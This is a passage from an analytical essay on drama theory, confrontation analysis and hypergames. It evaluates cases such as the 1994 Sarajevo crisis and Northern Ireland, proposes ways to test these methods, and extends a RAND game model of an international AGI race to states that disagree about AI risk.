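Drama theory lets characters change their preferences, their options and even the cast, so it seems able to explain any result. For example, it can be used to explain a government's standing firm by its anger, or its giving in by its resignation. Bennett, who helped to found drama theory, raised this objection. Influenced by the philosopher Karl Popper, he worried about theories that can explain anything but never quite predict. Bryant argued in *Drama theory: dispelling the myths* (2006) that prejudice and misinterpretation had helped to keep the theory from wider use, but this objection doesn't rest on a misunderstanding.

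Bennett defends drama theory by noting that ordinary game theory often can't predict outcomes either. Even if an analyst knows that both sides see a dispute as a game of chicken, any of the four outcomes may occur. But the analyst can expect certain behaviour, such as public commitments and claims to prefer disaster to defeat. In the same way, drama theory may predict how a character will try to escape a dilemma without predicting whether the attempt will succeed.

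He gives the example of two people playing a repeated game without talking. One wants to beat the other, who assumes they are a team trying to win as much as possible from the experimenter. The competitive player starts by winning at the partner's expense. When the partner angrily retaliates, the competitive player thinks the partner has finally learned how to play. In an old experiment at Sussex University, one player called the other "a bloody fool and very annoying".

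This prediction depends on knowing what the players believe, which an analyst of a real dispute usually doesn't. Bennett therefore suggests working backwards, which he calls diagnosis. The analyst starts with the parties' visible actions, uses the dilemmas to suggest several explanations, and notes which future events would support each one.

Good intuition may do just as well as a formal model. In October 1985, American aircraft forced down an Egyptian airliner carrying men accused of hijacking the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. The political scientist Philip Schrodt immediately wrote down his predictions, including that Egypt would protest but do little else and that Italy would refuse to extradite the hijackers. Most of his predictions were right. He called them "perfectly ordinary" and said he knew of no formal model that could come close. Bennett took this as a challenge and held that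 a model of a live dispute should add something to common sense.

In late January 2003, Bennett tried a confrontation analysis of the Iraq crisis, following DT1 and using only media reports. On the board, Saddam Hussein could comply fully with the demand to disarm, defy it, or do just enough to divide his opponents. The United States and Britain could attack, and wavering governments at the United Nations could support them or not. Bennett noticed from the board that the American and British aim was ambiguous. If they meant to remove Saddam whatever he did, Saddam had no reason to disarm first.

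The model left four explanations for Saddam's partial compliance:

- He expected an attack anyway.
- He thought partial compliance would satisfy the Americans.
- He hoped it would split the international community, and preferred an attack to giving in.
- He planned to comply at the last possible moment.

More than a year later, Bennett judged that nothing in the analysis looked "embarrassingly wrong". He also admitted that it had not predicted whether there would be a war or whether the United Nations would pass another resolution, and that he should have given more weight to the possibility that Iraq had no banned weapons. The four explanations together allowed for so many possibilities that events could hardly have refuted all of them. Bennett was also assessing his own analysis, and could not tell how much he would have seen without the model. The test still shows that one person can build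 a board from public information in a few days, and that doing so can expose unexamined assumptions.

There is little direct experimental evidence for drama theory. In 2002 Peter Murray-Jones and colleagues, including Howard, used the theory to predict experimental subjects' choices, and supporters cite the results as evidence for its claim about emotion. In 2010 Bryant still thought that experimental testing of the theory's basic propositions had barely started.

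No experiment can refute the theorem that characters without dilemmas have a trusted agreement, because it is a deduction. But the theory also includes the claim that characters with dilemmas are under pressure to change something, while those without can wait. To test this more strictly, analysts could find disputes where only one of two parties has dilemmas, file their boards in advance, and count how often that party moves first. Tossing a coin for each of 20 disputes would pick the right party 15 or more times only about 2 per cent of the time. A fairer comparison would be with the predictions of well-informed people like Schrodt who hadn't seen the boards.

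Computer simulation would also require drama theorists to be more specific. Bryant proposed in 2004 that drama theory could determine how agents behave in agent-based models, which simulate many individuals responding to one another. A programmer would have to decide which way out each agent takes and when. Those rules would be easier to prove wrong than a list of five possible ways out, which nearly always includes what happened.

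### Rehearsing on paper

The lists are more useful for preparation than for prediction. In the stage Bryant calls Rehearse, the analyst draws a tree of possible episodes. The current board is the root, each way out is a branch, and each branch leads to a new board with its own dilemmas. Part of the tree for the coalition talks looks like this:

- The government makes its election threat credible. Both sides now have a persuasion dilemma.
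  - The radicals promise to moderate. If the government doubts them, it has a trust dilemma.
  - The radicals threaten to vote down the budget, and the government believes them. It now has a persuasion dilemma over the budget as well.
- The government offers to adopt part of the programme, and the radicals agree to moderate but doubt the offer. They have a trust dilemma.
  - The government publishes the bill, and the radicals believe it. No dilemmas remain.
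  - The radicals pull out, and the government renews its threat. Everyone is back at the first board, probably with less goodwill.

The tree soon becomes too large to draw in full. With two dilemmas and five ways out of each, the first board has 10 branches, and there are about 1,000 paths after three rounds if later boards are similar. Howard presented a version of drama theory for such trees at the 2004 conference on conflict run by Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications (IMA). Bryant gives no fixed rule for choosing branches. A practical approach is to follow each move that would remove one of the client's dilemmas, ask what the other side would most like to do in reply, and stop when the branch reaches a position the client would not want to be in.

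A branch that ends without dilemmas may still be bad for the client. If the government accepts everything the radicals want and everybody believes it, no dilemmas remain, but the government may lose the next election. The analyst should compare the end of each branch with what the client wanted before the talks began.

### Rehearsing through role-play

A tree contains only moves the analyst has thought of, whereas in a role-play other people can surprise the client. Drama theorists developed a form of role-play called immersive drama, in which each player's briefing describes the character's relationships and disputes more than the character's history, personality and resources. A conventional briefing might describe the radicals' leader as a 52-year-old former lawyer with a talent for speeches. An immersive one would say that the government wants the party to moderate, that the leader doubts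 the threat of an election, and that the youth wing will walk out if the party gives way on rents. Howard's CCRP book includes an example briefing screen for someone playing the Bosnian government.

In an immersive drama, each player starts with a stand on every issue and can then talk to anyone. Players who want to change their stand have to convince the others that they mean it, and they have to invent any solution themselves. In some versions the pressure comes only from the other characters, while in others the organisers also introduce outside events. Bryant and a colleague used both designs with health service managers. Immersive drama can also help when the dispute is inside one organisation, whose members can't share a confrontation model. If names and details are lightly disguised, people can work through their own quarrel without admitting that it is theirs.

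*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the future of AI, uses a more conventional design. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games run between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted almost 200 hours in total. Usually, four teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies. On each turn, a team describes up to two policy actions in its own words and decides what AI research to fund. It can keep either decision secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

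The players are therefore free to invent options, as drama theory predicts people in a confrontation will. But the rules set each team's conditions for winning, so the players have less reason to reconsider what they want. An immersive drama on the same subject would start from what each company had promised its government and which of those promises the government doubted.

The game also has its own version of a trust dilemma. When teams agree to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly, the facilitator may ask each one in secret whether it will comply. Few games produced such an agreement, and when one did, usually at least one team with substantial research resources defected. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report several other patterns:

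- No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.
- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from getting there first.
- The Chinese government and the Chinese company often acted as a single team, while American companies were more likely to deceive their government.
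- Players in government teams struggled to think of new policies and mostly reacted to problems after they appeared.

The last pattern fits poorly with drama theory's claim that pressure makes people more inventive. But the game's design contributed to it. The designers arranged for companies to race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, and they set AI progress to run faster than they expected, though they later found that pace surprisingly accurate. The rules may also have contributed to the defections, because a team that breaks an agreement on the final turn doesn't have to face the others afterward, as a real government would.

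The evidence comes from the recollections of three facilitators, who helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They also exchanged lessons between games, so their impressions are not independent. They completed documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most of the players came from groups already interested in AI, and at least 39 games included people with expert knowledge. That helped make the players' actions realistic, but many players may also have arrived with similar ideas about how an AI race would go.

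The players also may not behave like the people they represent. Most came from Europe or the United States and felt more comfortable playing Western characters than Chinese ones, but the facilitators doubted that feeling confident made them more accurate. Even Americans had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other. China's more predictable behavior than the United States' in the role-plays may therefore reflect how Western players imagine China. For a client preparing for real talks, a surprising move in a role-play is a reason to check whether the other side could make it, but how often it occurs in role-plays is a poor guide to how likely it is in the real talks.

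## What use in defence and policy has shown

The most detailed published use of confrontation analysis in defence is Nigel Howard's study of a crisis in the siege of Sarajevo, done three years afterwards. It shows how an analyst would apply the method to a real operation, but not whether the method would have changed the outcome. Most of the other public cases also come from people who were developing or promoting the method they used.

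### Sarajevo, February 1994

The study was part of the 1997 research for Britain's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency, where Andrew Tait had suggested the project. Howard interviewed British officers who had served in Bosnia, but the interviews were not about this crisis. He took his facts from published accounts.

Bosnian Serb forces were shelling the city from the surrounding hills, while the Bosnian government's mainly Muslim forces defended it. The Serbs had more heavy weapons and the government had more infantry. On 5 February 1994, an explosion in the market square killed 69 people and wounded 200, by Howard's figures. Lieutenant General Sir Michael Rose, the UN commander in Bosnia, had already persuaded military commanders on both sides to accept a ceasefire in principle. The Serbs would move their heavy weapons at least 20 kilometres away or put them under UN control, and UN troops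 would stand between the two sides.

After the explosion, the Bosnian president, Alija Izetbegović, hoped that international outrage would bring air strikes against the Serbs and an end to the arms embargo on his government. He told his commanders to stay away from the ceasefire meeting. Rose angrily told Izetbegović that if they did not attend, he would publicly blame the Muslims for the explosion and for blocking a ceasefire. This board simplifies the one Howard describes in his CCRP book.

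| Option | Stated intentions | UN force's position | Government's position | Serbs' position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN force: blame the Muslims | Yes | No | No | Open |
| UN force: blame the Serbs and call air strikes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Serbs: cease fire and withdraw weapons | No | Yes | Open | No |
| Serbs: retaliate against UN staff | No | No | Open | No |
| Government: cease fire | No | Yes | No | Open |

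The threat worked on the government because public blame would have cost it the sympathy it was relying on. Izetbegović broke off a television interview, and his commanders went to the meeting. But the threat put no pressure on the Serbs, who would have been delighted if Rose had carried it out. It also created two difficulties for Rose. He had reason not to carry it out because he preferred to stay impartial, and doing so might have left him worse off than accepting the Serbs' position. Howard argues that Rose's anger made the threat believable.

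Using DT1, Howard found these dilemmas at each stage:

| Stage | UN force | Bosnian government | Bosnian Serbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Rose's threat | Persuasion, trust | Persuasion, trust | None |
| After Rose's threat | Persuasion, rejection, threat, trust | Persuasion, rejection, trust | None |
| After NATO's ultimatum | Persuasion, rejection, threat, trust | Persuasion, trust, cooperation, positioning | None |

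The study doesn't address whether the accusation was true. Howard mentions evidence that the Muslims were responsible, but in 2003 the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that the shell had come from Serb-held territory. An options board records whether others believe a threat, so an adviser has to check separately whether the client would be telling the truth.

NATO then gave the Serbs ten days to cease fire and withdraw their weapons or face air strikes. The Serbs had formally accepted Rose's terms, but they responded to the ultimatum by threatening to shoot down 40 aircraft in the first wave and to retaliate against UN staff. Howard therefore recorded them as rejecting the terms, reasoning that defiance is inconsistent with agreement. This reading is reasonable, but if he had taken their acceptance at face value, the UN force would have had a trust dilemma with them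 and no persuasion dilemma.

### How Russia's shift changed the dilemmas

The table shows the Serbs with no dilemmas even after the ultimatum. To explain this, Howard drew another board for the dispute among governments. Russia was implicitly threatening to back the Serbs if NATO bombed them. Howard assumed that the Serbs thought a confrontation between Russia and the West would end in Western concessions, and so preferred it to complying.

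The British prime minister, John Major, then visited Moscow, and Russia and Britain agreed on a joint position. Russia would back the Serbs if they withdrew their weapons. A Russian envoy, Vitaly Churkin, took this offer to the Serb leaders and promised Russian troops to supervise the withdrawal. The next board leaves out Britain's option of publicly opposing the bombing.

| Option | Threatened future before the shift | Threatened future after the shift | Western position | Serbs' position |
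|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: bomb the Serbs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Russia: back the Serbs against NATO | Yes | No | Open | Open |
| Serbs: cease fire and withdraw weapons | No | No | Yes | No |
| Serbs: retaliate against UN staff | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Only one entry in the threatened future changes, but it changes the dilemmas of every character:

| Character | Dilemmas before the shift | Dilemmas after the shift |
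|---|---|---|
| United States | Persuasion, rejection, threat, trust | Trust |
| Britain | Persuasion, rejection, trust | Rejection, trust |
| Russia | Threat | Trust |
| Bosnian Serbs | None | Persuasion, rejection |

The United States no longer had to fear a confrontation with Russia, so its threat to bomb became more credible. The Serbs now faced bombing without Russian support. They accepted the offer, and cheering crowds greeted the Russian troops.

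This explanation depends on a threat that Russia never stated. Howard inferred from the conditions attached to the offer that Russia would abandon the Serbs if they refused, but Churkin did not tell them so. The Serbs may instead have accepted because they wanted Russian troops on the ground, which fits the cheering crowds at least as well.

A DT2 analysis would miss Russia's shift, which Howard considers the decisive change. The Serbs' position did not include a demand for Russian backing, so Russia's intention to withhold it conflicts with nothing on the board and creates no dilemma. If the Serbs believed the air strikes would happen, they would have a persuasion dilemma both before and after the shift. Version 2.5 could record the change as the end of the West's sufficiency dilemma, since the threat to bomb was now strong enough to make the Serbs give way.

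All the parties now had the same position, but Howard called this resolution "deceptive". He judged that the government and the Serbs both wanted to break the ceasefire at some point, which left the UN force with a trust dilemma.

### Would the analysis have helped Rose?

Howard also imagined how the crisis might have gone if Rose had used confrontation analysis. In this version, Rose plans his threat to blame the Muslims instead of making it in anger, and finds a way to make the government more willing to cooperate. He notices that the Serbs' confidence depends on Russia. With his superiors' approval, he tells the Serbs that Russia will desert them and that NATO can't back down from its ultimatum. The Serbs give in sooner, and Rose avoids the concessions he actually offered, such as letting them leave some guns in place under UN monitoring.

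The exercise's weak point is Rose's credibility with the Serbs. He would have said that Russia was about to desert them whether or not it was true, so by Howard's theorem his words alone should not have convinced them. Howard concedes that they might have held out until they heard from Russia directly. The exercise also relies on knowledge of what Russia did, whereas Moscow was sending conflicting signals at the time. Howard thought that hindsight made the exercise "questionable, if not useless" as a test of the method.

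The plan would also have required Rose to stop preferring a Serb refusal over air strikes. He had good reasons to be reluctant, since he feared for his staff and for the delivery of aid. After NATO bombed Serb targets in May 1995, Serb forces took hundreds of UN personnel hostage.

One finding depends much less on hindsight. The Western governments were arguing over how to make the Serbs comply, and their board did not include the Bosnian government, which they assumed wanted the same ceasefire they did. Someone drawing the two boards during the crisis could have noticed the missing character and warned Rose that nobody above him was dealing with the Bosnian government.

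Other officers in Bosnia managed confrontations without the method. Later research found that commanders there had adapted artillery-planning procedures to decide how to pressure, for example, a mayor and police chief who would not protect returning refugees. Howard wrote that this worked, though he expected confrontation analysis to work better. A fair evaluation would have to compare the method with what capable officers already do.

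### Rupert Smith's account

General Sir Rupert Smith is the best-known supporter of confrontation analysis. He commanded the UN force in Bosnia in 1995, and when he left Sarajevo after a year, The Independent judged that peace there owed more to him than he would admit. He heard Howard explain the method at a seminar in 1998, so it can't have guided his decisions in Bosnia.

In his book *The Utility of Force*, Smith wrote that his discussions with Howard helped him put his thoughts in order, and that for the first time he was "able to understand my experiences within a theoretical model" that he could use further. The influence shows in a 2007 talk, recorded in Carnegie Council's *The Utility of Force*. He argued that soldiers in modern wars fight to create conditions in which diplomacy, economic development or legal measures can produce the result. They aim to change an opponent's intentions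 rather than destroy the opponent, so a conflict can end in a military victory while the wider confrontation continues.

This is good evidence that an experienced commander found the ideas useful for understanding his past, but weaker evidence that they would improve a commander's decisions, because people can often find a pattern in events once they know how they ended. Smith also wrote a paper with Howard and Tait applying the method to Bosnia and the 1991 Gulf War, so he was not a detached judge.

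### Arms control and Northern Ireland

Analysts used Howard's earlier method, metagame analysis, to advise on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union. The talks began in 1969 and led to a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972. Advising on them was a more demanding use than the Sarajevo study because the negotiators had not yet reached an agreement.

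The subject suits the method because each side might hold back from building new missile defences if it expected the other to respond by building its own. But short histories of the method mention the advice and omit which options the analysts listed, what they recommended and whether any negotiator followed it. The treaty is not evidence that the method worked, since the negotiators had many other advisers and reasons to agree.

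Howard's model of the Northern Ireland peace talks is easier to examine. He built it for his CCRP book, after the events it covers. It begins in 1997, when Tony Blair became Britain's prime minister. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) was offering a ceasefire if its political wing, Sinn Féin, could join the talks. Britain and the Unionists, who wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, insisted that the IRA disarm first.

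| Option | Threatened future | IRA's position | British and Unionist position |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRA: cease fire | No | Yes | Yes ? |
| IRA: disarm | No | No | Yes |
| Britain: admit Sinn Féin to the talks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unionists: leave the talks | No | No ? | No |

The question marks show that the Unionists doubted the IRA would keep a ceasefire, and the IRA doubted the Unionists would stay in fair talks. Britain had a persuasion dilemma because the IRA preferred exclusion from the talks to disarming.

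Blair's government solved this by accepting the IRA's position. The IRA declared a new ceasefire, and Britain made clear that the talks would go ahead even if the Unionists left. The Unionists joined because they did not want Britain to settle Northern Ireland's future with their enemies in their absence.

In Howard's account, Britain now had a positioning dilemma, because it still preferred the Unionist position to the one it was defending. It couldn't argue that its new position was better, only that the Unionists' was unrealistic. DT2 drops this dilemma as unimportant, but the case suggests advisers should still watch for it, since it limited the arguments Britain could use.

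The model is less successful at explaining why Britain moved when it did. The previous Conservative government faced the same persuasion dilemma and did not change its position. Howard points out that it depended on Unionist votes in Parliament and that changing position would have given it a positioning dilemma. Both reasons are plausible, but the board did not include the parliamentary votes, and Blair's government accepted the positioning dilemma. The election explains much of how Britain got out of the persuasion dilemma that the model identified.

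Howard also built a larger board for the Downing Street Declaration of 1993, a joint statement by the British and Irish governments, and listed the options of outside parties in a separate section of the board. He used such detailed boards to check what a simple one had left out.

### Who may profit from digital genetic data

A more recent policy study uses hypergames to examine an ongoing dispute over genetic sequence data. Researchers can often work with an organism's sequence from a database without the organism itself. International rules let countries ask for a share of the benefits when others use their genetic material, but governments disagree over how to treat the sequence data. Some see it as a common resource that should be open to everyone, and others as a national resource that each country should control. The Cali Fund, which countries agreed on in 2024, is a partial compromise,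 but disputes remain over who should pay, who should receive the money and how to enforce the rules.

Bol (2025), in *More Than Just a Game*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, modelled this as a dispute between countries that provide genetic resources and countries that use them. Bol drew on anonymous interviews with people familiar with the negotiations. Each side chooses between openness and national control. A "liberal" country cares about how much it gains, while a "realist" one cares about its power relative to others. This gives four basic games:

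| | User is liberal | User is realist |
|---|---|---|
| Provider is liberal | Game 1 | Game 2 |
| Provider is realist | Game 3 | Game 4 |

The provider and the user can hold 16 possible pairs of beliefs about which game they are in, and in 12 of these they see different games. Bol analysed what happens when players choose by expected payoff and when they try to limit their risk, and then examined how surprises might change their beliefs.

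Openness often gave the greatest total benefit, but national control was usually more stable because the parties mistrusted each other. Suppose the provider and the user are both liberal but each thinks the other is a realist, so the provider believes it is in game 2 and the user believes it is in game 3. The provider has reason to restrict its data to avoid exploitation, and the user has reason to protect itself too. Each then sees the behaviour it expected and has little reason to change its mind.

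In the thesis, Bol concluded that voluntary payments and transparency would probably not be enough, because both sides seem to regard each other as realists. Bol recommended enforceable rules, with user countries acting first, for example by requiring their companies to pay.

That advice is sensible, but the model gives it only limited support. Bol assigned the payoffs, so the results partly reflect Bol's judgement of what liberal and realist countries want. Testing other payoffs shows how much the results depend on them, but not which payoffs are right. The categories also affect the result, because both sides are liberal and correct about each other in only one of the 16 pairs. Agreement would therefore look rare unless something made that pair more likely than the rest. The real groups of providers and users also contain many governments that disagree among themselves. Because the interviews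 are anonymous, readers can't check whether the negotiators would recognise the games attributed to them.

This hypergame, unlike the one of the fall of France, was built before anyone knew the outcome, so later negotiations could test it. For example, if user countries adopted enforceable payments and providers still restricted their data, mistrust about payment would be a less convincing explanation for the restrictions.

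### How strong the evidence is

These cases show that analysts can apply the methods to complicated disputes and find questions worth asking. None of the cases has a comparison group, however, so they do not show that clients who use the methods do better than clients who don't. Practitioners have also published few cases, and may have chosen those that went well. The experiments by Murray-Jones and colleagues tested predictions about people's choices, not whether the method helps a client.

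The wider field has the same problem. Midgley, Cavana and colleagues (2013), in *Towards a new framework for evaluating systemic problem structuring methods*, found that most support for methods that involve people in decisions comes from researchers' reflections on their own work, usually single cases. They cite a comparison of 239 cases of public participation, which found that intensive processes such as mediation workshops did better than public meetings. That is mildly encouraging, but the comparison did not look at problem structuring methods separately. Kogetsidis (2025), in *Dealing with complexity*, reviewed applications published over 15 years, but counting applications cannot show whether a method helps the people who use it.

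Practitioners often reply that the purpose is insight, so participants are the right people to judge. In *Cognitive change and consensus forming in facilitated modelling*, de Gooyert, Rouwette and colleagues (2022) tested how far such judgements can be trusted by measuring participants' views before and after eight workshops in which a facilitator helped a group build a model. Participants' views changed and moved closer together. But their sense of how much their thinking had changed was unrelated to the actual change, and their sense of agreement was only modestly related to their actual agreement.

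This weakens the case for relying on testimonials, including Smith's. The workshops may still have been useful, since the measured changes were real, but an ordinary meeting might have produced them too. De Gooyert (2023), in *Improving facilitated modelling*, also warns of "false consensus", in which people think they agree when they do not. One possible cause is that they avoid sensitive subjects. A researcher replying to de Gooyert reported that many groups using models without a facilitator never discussed their disagreements openly. Some of the benefit that people credit to the model may therefore come from a skilled facilitator.

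*On the usefulness of soft OR models in decision making* (Lami and Tavella, 2019) compared three workshops with master's students. Two used different problem structuring methods, which were not based on games, and the third used neither. The approaches varied in usefulness, and the structured methods were not clearly better overall. Because each approach had only one workshop, differences between the groups could explain the results as well as differences between the methods could.

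Research on forecasting offers the closest model for testing confrontation analysis. In 2002, Kesten Green gave people descriptions of six real conflicts and asked them to predict what the parties had decided. Game theorists were right 37 per cent of the time, people using unaided judgement 28 per cent, and people who acted out the conflicts in role-plays 64 per cent. The game theorists were not using confrontation analysis, so the study doesn't show how well that method would do. It does show that researchers can compare ways of thinking about a conflict, and that role-play is worth including in such comparisons.

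### What a fair test would measure

Midgley and colleagues argue that an evaluation should consider the context, the participants' purposes, the method and the outcomes together, since the same method can succeed in one situation and fail in another. Their questionnaire has 14 questions about what a workshop achieved and 13 about what went wrong. Some of it would suit a hypergame workshop within one organisation. It would suit confrontation analysis less well, because that method usually helps one party deal with others who aren't in the room, and agreement among that party's staff is little use if they all misjudge the other side.

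A better test would give similar disputes to several groups of advisers with the same amount of time. One group would use options boards or hypergames, another would have a skilled facilitator but no game-based model, and a third would use role-play. Each group would record its advice before the outcome was known. The researchers could then measure:

- whether analysts working separately from the same documents find the same dilemmas
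- how many of the other side's later moves each group anticipated, and how many it predicted that never happened
- how closely the client's picture of the other side matches that side's own account
- whether the client changed its decision, judged against a sealed note of what it had planned to do
- whether any agreement lasted, and how the other parties judged it

The last measure matters because a client's success may be a bad result for everyone else. Rose's threat brought the Bosnian government to the table, but the government probably would not have called that a success for the method.

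Such a test would need many disputes. If one approach predicted decisions correctly 40 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, researchers would need about 100 independent forecasts from each approach to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Laboratory exercises could supply that many forecasts, but Midgley and colleagues point out that people may behave differently when their decisions have no lasting consequences. Field tests are more realistic, but similar disputes are hard to find, and withholding help from one community for comparison may be unethical.

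Researchers could overcome part of this problem by having groups of advisers work on the same live dispute, giving the client only one group's advice, and comparing the groups. Confidentiality would be less of an obstacle if an outside body held the sealed boards and forecasts and published only the totals, because clients would not have to reveal which disputes they were in.

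## Modelling different beliefs about AI risk as a hypergame

Governments may disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and each may be wrong about what the others think. A hypergame can represent both problems, but nobody appears to have published a hypergame of AI governance. The survey by Trencsenyi and colleagues can't confirm this, because it excludes works in which only an outside analyst used the hypergame. The most similar work may be *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, a student essay that bases its analysis on the benefits and harms the United States and China perceive.

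RAND, an American research organisation, has published an ordinary game that is simple enough to convert into a hypergame. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) describe two countries deciding how fast to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. They assume that both countries see the benefits and risks alike, and they list differing perceptions as a subject for future work.

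### The RAND model

Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI first. The payoffs depend on four numbers:

- A is what the first country to develop AGI receives.
- B is what the second country receives, from using AGI once the other has developed it.
- x is a country's chance of being first if it stays at baseline and only the other accelerates. It lies between 0 and 0.5.
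- c is the cost of acceleration, which covers dangers such as losing control of the AI, its misuse to make weapons, or a war between great powers. Both countries pay c if either one accelerates.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. The table gives Country 1's expected payoffs, and Country 2's are the mirror image.

| Country 1's choice | Country 2 stays at baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
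|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose Country 2 stays at baseline. By accelerating, Country 1 raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Being first instead of second is worth A − B, so the expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the price is c. The game changes type where the two are equal:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) = c

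If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, each country prefers to stay at baseline as long as the other does. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and its payoffs are ordered as in the stag hunt.

If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 always does better by accelerating too, however high it estimates the danger to be. It incurs c either way, and accelerating improves its chance of being first.

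The report's appendix wrongly lists chicken as possible if second place is worth more than first and the baseline country is more likely to be first. With x = 0.9, A = 2, B = 10 and c = 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and no positive value of c turns it into chicken.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.1, so the switch point is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. Unlike the ranks in earlier tables, these payoffs measure how much better one outcome is than another. Each cell gives Row's payoff first, and equilibria are in bold.

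| c = 1: prisoner's dilemma | Column stays at baseline | Column accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Row stays at baseline | 6, 6 | 1.8, 8.2 |
| Row accelerates | 8.2, 1.8 | **5, 5** |

| c = 5: stag hunt | Column stays at baseline | Column accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Row stays at baseline | **6, 6** | −2.2, 4.2 |
| Row accelerates | 4.2, −2.2 | **1, 1** |

In the stag hunt, a country that puts the probability of the other staying at baseline at q does better to stay at baseline itself when q is greater than 3.2/c. It needs to be more than 64 per cent sure of the other's restraint at c = 5, but only more than 32 per cent sure at c = 10. At c = 1, staying at baseline is the worse choice even if the country is certain that the other will do the same.

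One of RAND's payoff rules is debatable. Both countries lose c if either accelerates, even if the one that stays at baseline wins the race. An analyst could instead subtract c only when the winner had accelerated. In the example, this would move the switch point to about 3.6, and the games at c = 1 and c = 5 would stay the same type. But if c were above 32, a country under this rule would stay at baseline even against a rival that was accelerating, because it could prevent the danger by winning.

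### Three hypergames

Now suppose one of the two states is confident and thinks that c = 1, while the other is cautious and thinks that c = 5. They agree on the other numbers.

When the disagreement is hidden, each state assumes the other shares its estimate. The confident state sees a prisoner's dilemma, so it accelerates and expects its rival to do the same. The cautious state sees a stag hunt and trusts the other to prefer the better equilibrium, so it stays at baseline. By its own estimate, the confident state gets 8.2 when it expected 5, while the cautious state gets −2.2 when it expected 6.

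**Discovered disagreement.** The cautious state learns that its rival thinks c = 1. It now knows the rival will accelerate, so it accelerates too and gets 1 instead of −2.2. The confident state gets the 5 it expected and learns nothing about its rival's fears.

**Mistaken suspicion.** Both states think c = 5, but each believes the other thinks c = 1. Each expects the other to accelerate, so it accelerates too. They get 1 each, although both would have preferred to stay at baseline and get 6. Each sees the other accelerate as predicted, so neither has reason to question its belief about the other.

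| Hypergame | c as each state sees it | c as each thinks the other sees it | Choices | Payoffs by each state's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden disagreement | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 | Accelerate, baseline | 8.2, −2.2 |
| Discovered disagreement | 1 and 5 | 1 and 1 | Both accelerate | 5, 1 |
| Mistaken suspicion | 5 and 5 | 1 and 1 | Both accelerate | 1, 1 |

### When correcting a mistake helps

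Correcting a misperception can therefore start a race or make it possible to avoid one. If two states wrongly suspect each other, learning the truth could raise each state's payoff from 1 to 6. If a cautious state wrongly trusts a confident one, learning the truth makes the cautious state race.

Under RAND's rules, that extra racer adds no danger, because c applies in full as soon as one country accelerates. The cautious state gains 3.2 and the confident one loses 3.2. But Abraham and colleagues point out that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one. Suppose the cautious state thinks c would rise from 5 to 7 if both accelerated. It would still join the race, because −1 is better than −2.2. By its estimate, the correction would then raise the danger for everyone and leave the other state with −1 instead of 4.2.

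Mistaken suspicion is also hard to clear up. Suppose only one state learns that its rival is worried. If it assumes the rival knows that it is worried too, it will stay at baseline while the rival accelerates, and get a payoff of −2.2. If it realises that the rival still suspects it, it will keep racing. Each state needs to learn that the other is worried, and to know that the other has learned the same.

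A state can't achieve this just by announcing that it is worried, any more than a hunter can prove good faith by saying "I'm hunting the stag." Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs ways to share information and verify what each country is doing. But if both states are already racing, inspectors will correctly report that each is accelerating, and each government may take the report as proof that the other isn't afraid. The states would have to arrange to slow down together, with inspectors already in place to confirm it.

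### Disagreements about the prize and the timing

Two governments can agree about the danger and still see different games, because they may disagree about, for example, what second place is worth. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting China to be better at using it. If B is larger than A, staying at baseline is the better choice whatever the other country does. If China's leaders did think this way and the American government didn't know, it would be racing a country that wasn't trying to reach AGI first.

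The governments may also disagree about timing. In a longer version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, the countries keep investing, round after round, until AGI arrives. Until then, they earn returns from ordinary AI. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Let C be what each country earns per round while both stay at baseline, and F what a country earns by accelerating alone. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when:

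((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

In the example with c = 1, the expression in square brackets is 2.2. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, restraint is stable as long as staying at baseline earns at least 0.25 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, staying at baseline has to earn more than 2.2 extra per round. So a government that thinks AGI is far away may regard an agreement as stable while one that expects it soon does not, even if they agree on every other number.

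### Can one country's caution reduce the danger?

Researchers also disagree about whether holding back does any good once a rival is racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race in which the first country to deploy AGI takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would ruin both sides. Since the catastrophe would hit a country whether it deployed first or waited, its size cancels out when the country compares the two choices. Under some conditions, which Tan calls the "suicide region", countries deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it overall. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger, because it lowers the expected value of deploying without making anyone wait.

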